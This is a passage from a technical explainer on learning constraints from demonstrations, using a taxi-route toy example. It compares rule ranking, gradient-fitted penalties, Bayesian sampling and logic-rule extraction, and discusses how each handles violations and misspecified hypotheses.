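so A has a probability of 0.1353 / 0.2034 = 0.665. The rewards of the ten trips add up to 7 × (−3) + 3 × (−4) = −33, and the log-likelihood is −33 − 10 ln 0.2034 = −17.08.

Under "no A", the first term disappears and Z falls to 0.0681. The log-likelihood rises to −33 − 10 ln 0.0681 = −6.13. The other two rules forbid routes the driver used, so the recorded trips rule them out.

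The two remaining candidates differ by 10.94, so the trips are about 57,000 times as probable under "no A" as under the other. With equal priors, the odds in favour of "no A" are also about 57,000 to 1. An observer who believed beforehand that only one such route in a thousand is closed would still end up 98 per cent sure of "no A".

Large odds only show that "no A" beats the alternatives on the list, so the observer should also check that it fits the trips. It predicts 7.3 trips on B and 2.7 on C, and the driver made seven and three. The odds also depend on β. With β = 0.5, they fall to about 1,200 to 1 and the predictions become 6.2 and 3.8 trips. Those predictions still fit well enough that the observer can't tell from ten trips which β is right.

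### A penalty that never stops growing

In the gradient method, the observer adds a penalty w to the cost of A and looks for the value of w that makes the observed trips most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to w is the expected number of trips on A minus the observed number. None of the 10 observed trips used A, so the slope is 10 × P(A).

| Penalty on A | P(A) | Slope | Log-likelihood |
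|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 6.65 | −17.08 |
| 2 | 0.212 | 2.12 | −8.51 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.13 | −6.27 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −6.13 |

As with anything the taxi drivers never did, the slope never reaches zero, so the penalty keeps growing and becomes a ban only in the limit. Its size depends on when the search stops. With a step size of 0.1, the penalty is 5.3 after 100 steps, 7.6 after 1,000 and 9.9 after 10,000.

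These differences hardly matter on the old roads. The ten trips are 88 per cent as probable under a penalty of 5 as under a ban, so the data barely distinguish the two. But if roadworks add 4 to the costs of B and C, the penalty from 100 steps predicts that the driver will take A on 36 per cent of trips, while the penalty from 10,000 steps predicts 0.5 per cent. Both penalties were inferred from the same ten trips, and they differ only because the observer ran the gradient search for longer in one case.

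### One trip on the forbidden route

Now suppose the driver took A once, B six times and C three times. Strict ranking rejects "no A" because one trip broke it. Only "no rule" survives, although it predicts between six and seven trips on A and the driver took only one. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that violations may lead their method to choose a less restrictive rule in this way.

The gradient method works without any changes. The slope is now 10 × P(A) − 1, which is zero when P(A) is 0.1, at a penalty of 2.88.

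Giving each rule a violation rate can fix the ranking, as in the score that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used for temporal rules. Here the baseline can be a driver who knows the costs but has no rule, instead of random actions. This driver avoids A by chance on 33.5 per cent of trips. If the rule holds on 90 per cent of trips, each compliant trip multiplies the rule's odds by 0.9 / 0.335 = 2.69, and each violation multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.665 = 0.15. Nine compliant trips and one violation give odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the rule.

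The table shows what happens as violations become more common.

| Trips on A, out of ten | Odds for a strict "no A" | Odds for "no A" with violations | Fitted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57,000 to 1 | 57,000 to 1 | No limit |
| 1 | Ruled out | 1,100 to 1 | 2.88 |
| 3 | Ruled out | 16 to 1 | 1.53 |
| 5 | Ruled out | 1.8 to 1 | 0.69 |

These odds slightly overstate the support for the rule, because they use the violation rate that best fits the demonstrations. If the observer instead averages over all rates from 0 to 100 per cent, one violation gives odds of 260 to 1 for the rule, and five violations give about 1.5 to 1 against it.

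With one violation, the repaired ranking and the fitted penalty both predict that people on the old roads take A on 10 per cent of trips, B on 66 per cent and C on 24 per cent. Once the roadworks begin, the penalty of 2.88 is smaller than the reward lost by taking another route, so the gradient model predicts A on 86 per cent of trips. The repaired ranking still predicts 10 per cent, because its rule is one that people break one time in ten.

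*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) takes the second view and infers soft constraints in the budget form. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the budget is given in advance, the program learns what counts against it, and the training penalises a policy only when its average cost exceeds the budget. A penalty is the better description if the driver took A because they were late and decided it was worth a fine, while the violation rate is better if they missed a sign. One trip doesn't reveal the driver's reason, so the observer would have to ask, or watch what happens when the other routes get worse.

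A regulariser can produce the same penalty without any violation. Suppose the driver never took A and the program subtracts w from the log-likelihood to stop the penalty growing forever. The slope is again 10 × P(A) − 1, and the search again stops at 2.88. Anyone who sees only the learned penalty can't tell whether it came from one violation or from the regulariser.

### Twenty optional clauses

Four candidates are easy to rank, but the list doubles with each optional clause a rule can include. With 20 clauses, such as "no motorways", "no school zones" and "no left turns", there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At 0.4 seconds each, the average for the temporal rules, ranking them all would take nearly five days. With 30 clauses, it would take more than 13 years.

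If the observer assumes that the rule has at most three clauses, only 1,351 combinations remain, and scoring them all would take nine minutes. A greedy search that adds one clause at a time would need at most 210 scores, but it may miss the best combination.

Gradient search needs only 20 penalties, one for each clause. Each step takes one planning calculation (a backward and a forward pass), which gives the slope for all 20 at once, so a search of 200 steps takes 200 planning calculations. But a sum of penalties treats the clauses separately. To represent "no school zones when it is dark", someone would have to add that combination as a separate feature.

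With fixed features, gradient search also can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. *X-MEN* (Ding and Xue, 2022) proves a version of this for drivers who must obey hard rules the observer already knows. These rules can apply to a whole trajectory. For example, one requires at least half of a trajectory's states to lie in a shaded area, which no ban on single moves can express. To estimate the gradient for the unknown reward, the program samples only trajectories that obey the rules. It draws each sample by adding random conditions, each of which removes about half of the remaining trajectories, until one is left.

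The proof bounds the gap between the learned and the best log-likelihood. One part of the bound halves when the number of steps doubles, and another depends on how many trajectories the program samples at each step. The bound also grows with the distance between the starting weights and the best ones. When nobody takes A, the best penalty on A is infinite, so the bound is useless for that penalty.

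X-MEN is most useful when the observer knows some of the rules. If the driver had told the observer that A is closed, the observer could delete A and fit only the difference in cost between B and C, which would be 0.85 instead of 1. In Ding and Xue's experiments, all the trajectories their program produced obeyed the known rules, while at least 60 per cent of those from competing methods broke them.

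The table compares the two kinds of search.

| | Ranking a list | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Planning calculations | One per candidate, unless one pass can score many | One per step, for any number of penalties |
| An extra optional clause | Doubles the list | Adds one penalty |
| Local optima | None if the program scores every candidate | None with fixed features, possible with neural networks |
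| Readability | The answer is a written rule | The answer is a set of prices or a network |
| A violating demonstration | Eliminates strict rules, weakens tolerant ones | Lowers the penalty |
| Uncertainty | Odds for every candidate | A single best value, unless the program also measures the curvature |

The earlier cases show that which method is faster depends on the details. Scobee and Sastry could score every individual ban in one pass, so adding six bans took only seven rounds, including the one that triggered the stop. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used implications between rules to skip most of their list. A gradient search can be slower, particularly if every step requires training a new robot policy, as in the neural methods.

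The curvature in the last row measures how sharply the log-likelihood bends at its highest point. With one violation in ten trips, it is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9, which gives the penalty of 2.88 a standard error of about 1.05. If the driver never takes A, the curve flattens as the penalty grows and the standard error increases without limit, so ten clean trips are not enough to determine the size of the penalty.

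A single best value can also hide an ambiguity. Suppose A is the only route that passes a school and the only one that crosses a narrow bridge. "No schools" and "no bridge" then have equal odds and appear as a tie in a ranking. A gradient search that starts with both penalties at zero raises them together and, with one violation, stops when each is 1.44. A new route that passes a school but has no bridge then gets a penalty of 1.44, when it should get 2.88 if schools were the reason or zero if the bridge was.

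### Sampling rules instead of listing them

An observer can keep track of such ties without scoring the whole list. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) infers a posterior distribution over constraints by sampling. Each candidate combines a set of forbidden states with a penalty for entering them. The program changes the current candidate slightly, computes how probable the demonstrations are under the new version, and then accepts or rejects the change.

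In the example with one trip on A, suppose the current candidate is "no rule" and the program proposes "A is forbidden, with a penalty of 3". The trips are 1,097 times as probable under the proposal, so the program accepts it. If it later proposes going back, it accepts with probability 1 in 1,097. With equal priors and only these two candidates, it would spend 99.9 per cent of its time on the rule, which is the rule's posterior probability. The procedure also works with many candidates and does not have to visit them all, although it may need a long time to find every plausible region. Ten thousand samples at 0.4 seconds each would take a little over an hour, compared with five days for the full list of 20 clauses.

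Liu and colleagues say each run uses the previous run's posterior as its prior. Taken literally, this would be wrong unless each run had new demonstrations. Using the same ten clean trips twice would turn odds of 57,000 to 1 into more than three billion to 1.

The posterior is most useful for rules about which the data provide little evidence. If there were a fourth route, D, with a cost of 8, and A were closed, a driver with no other rule would take D about once in 200 trips, so ten trips without it mean very little. A strict ranking still bans D, and a gradient search slowly raises its penalty. A sampler that gives a ban on D a prior of 50 per cent ends up at 51 per cent, which shows that the trips contain almost no information about D. The observer has to look at the probability for each route to see this, because the single most probable rule still bans D.

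Papadimitriou and colleagues report that their sampler was more accurate than earlier methods and led to safer policies. The sampler can learn from partial trajectories and imperfect demonstrators, and the posterior can guide requests for more demonstrations. They also propose a version that infers constraints separately in different parts of the environment and then combines them. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have tested the sampler mainly on discrete states and extending it to continuous ones is an open problem.

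Computing a new policy for each proposal takes the most computation. Papadimitriou's doctoral thesis, *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, includes a later method that avoids this by using groups of demonstrations ranked from better to worse. To explain a ranking, the program only has to compare the penalised rewards of the recorded trips, so it doesn't need a sum over every possible route. In the procedure given in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024), the program picks a feature at random at each step and either switches its constraint on or off or changes its penalty. It can therefore learn constraints of different severity, but someone has to supply the rankings, and they must include some worse behaviour.

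People who use a learned constraint may need a decision instead of a distribution. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level and aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. Its network estimates a range for the probability that a trajectory is allowed, and the program uses a value near the bottom of the range. For example, if the estimate is 0.9 but based on little data, there might be a 5 per cent chance that the true probability is below 0.72, so the program would use 0.72. With ten times as much data, it would use about 0.85. The user can also stop collecting demonstrations once the policy performs well enough at the chosen confidence level.

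### Turning a fitted model back into a rule

Gradient search can also produce a written rule if the program extracts one at the end. Baert, Leroux and Simoens tried this in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, using a simulated walker that had to cross a partly closed square area from bottom left to top right.

They first trained a network to compress and reconstruct the states that the demonstrators visited. It reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. They then trained a second walker, without information about the closed area, to take the shortest route. The program labelled a place as probably forbidden if this walker went there and the network reconstructed it badly, because this meant the place was worth visiting but the demonstrators had avoided it. This repeats the argument from better routes, but uses reconstruction error instead of a maximum-entropy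 likelihood.

Finally, a small network learned to separate the two kinds of places. Its layers correspond to simple comparisons and the logical operations "and" and "or", so gradient descent can train it and people can read the result. It learned the rule that a place is forbidden if x < 10.9 and y > 7.6. The area forbidden by this rule and the true closed area overlapped by 86 per cent (shared area divided by the total area covered by the two).

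The researchers then let some of the demonstrators ignore the rule.

| Demonstrators who ignored the rule | Learned rule | Overlap with the true area |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

Baert and colleagues conclude that the method can learn appropriate constraints with up to 20 per cent violations. That seems generous given an overlap of 0.67, though one bad demonstration clearly doesn't make the method fail. At 20 per cent the learned area was too large, which would make a robot overcautious, but at 30 per cent it shrank to a strip at the top, which would let a robot walk through much of the closed area. The researchers call the results preliminary, and the only features were two coordinates. With hundreds of features, a rule extracted this way could be as hard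 to read as the network it came from.

### When the true rule is missing

All of these methods choose among the rules they are given. Suppose the driver never took A, took B only twice, and took C eight times, because A is closed, B is closed after dark, and eight of the trips were at night. The observer did not record the time of day and uses the same list of four rules.

The odds for "no A" over "no rule" are still 57,000 to 1, because they depend only on the driver never taking A. But "no A" now fits the trips very poorly. It predicts 7.3 trips on B, and if it were the whole rule, two or fewer would happen in about one of every 1,400 sets of ten trips. An observer who checks only the odds will be confident in a rule that leaves out half of what the driver obeys.

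Keeping a full posterior doesn't fix this. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that methods that track uncertainty estimate which of their hypotheses might be correct, but not whether any of them is. It proposes that a robot should also estimate how well its hypotheses explain a person's behaviour, and learn less from behaviour they explain badly. The researchers demonstrated this on a seven-joint robot arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections.

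The rationality parameter β can have this effect in the driver's case. Under "no A", the best-fitting β is 0, because the driver more often takes the lower-reward of the two remaining routes. With β = 0, someone with no rule would choose A a third of the time, so the odds for "no A" fall from 57,000 to 1 to 58 to 1. The low β is also a sign that the model is missing something.

A gradient search can hide the same problem. If every route has its own penalty, the program raises the penalty on A without limit and sets the penalty on B to 2.39. The model then predicts two trips on B and eight on C. These totals match the observed ones exactly, so comparing totals doesn't reveal the error. The model predicts the same mixture by day and by night, and a robot that followed it would sometimes take B after dark. More flexible features make a wrong model harder to notice, so the observer should check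 predictions separately for different times, places and people.

If the observer had recorded the time of day, the list could have included "no A, and no B after dark". The trips are about 37,000 times as probable under this rule as under "no A" alone. But with enough extra clauses, some will fit a small record by chance, so a new clause needs testing on trips that were not used to find it.

Some gaps in the list are less serious. In Stocking and colleagues' simulation of standing up from a chair, the true region did not line up with any of the candidates, but the top two matched it closely. A list of regions can approximate a region that is missing from it, though not a rule about the time of day.

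### Choosing a method

Ranking is the better choice when people can write down the plausible rules in advance and someone has to approve the result. A company that wants to know which of 50 written traffic policies its drivers follow has little reason to fit penalties. It should rank the policies in a way that allows for violations, check the fit in case the drivers follow none of them, and report the runners-up. If the candidates are bans that can be scored together in one pass, greedy search extends ranking to quite large environments.

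Gradient search makes more sense when the answer is a matter of degree, such as how much extra time people will spend to avoid a busy junction, or when there are too many combinations of features to list. The learned numbers are then useful for predicting how the same people will behave in similar conditions. Using them as prohibitions is riskier, since a penalty may be large because of the number of training steps. Known prohibitions should stay outside the fit, as in X-MEN.

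Sampling is worth the computation when a wrong rule would have serious consequences and the environment is small enough to plan in many thousands of times. It is also the natural choice if the observer can ask for more demonstrations, because the posterior shows which rules are still in doubt. Rule extraction suits continuous environments with a few meaningful measurements, provided someone tests the extracted rule as well as the network it came from.

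The methods can also work in sequence. An observer with 20 clauses could fit penalties first, keep the ten clauses with the largest penalties, and rank their 1,024 combinations in about seven minutes. Clauses dropped in the first stage can't come back, so it would be wise to keep any that would matter greatly for safety, even if their penalties are small. For example, fitting penalties to the driver's ten trips would give a fourth route, D, a small penalty whether or not it led over a cliff.
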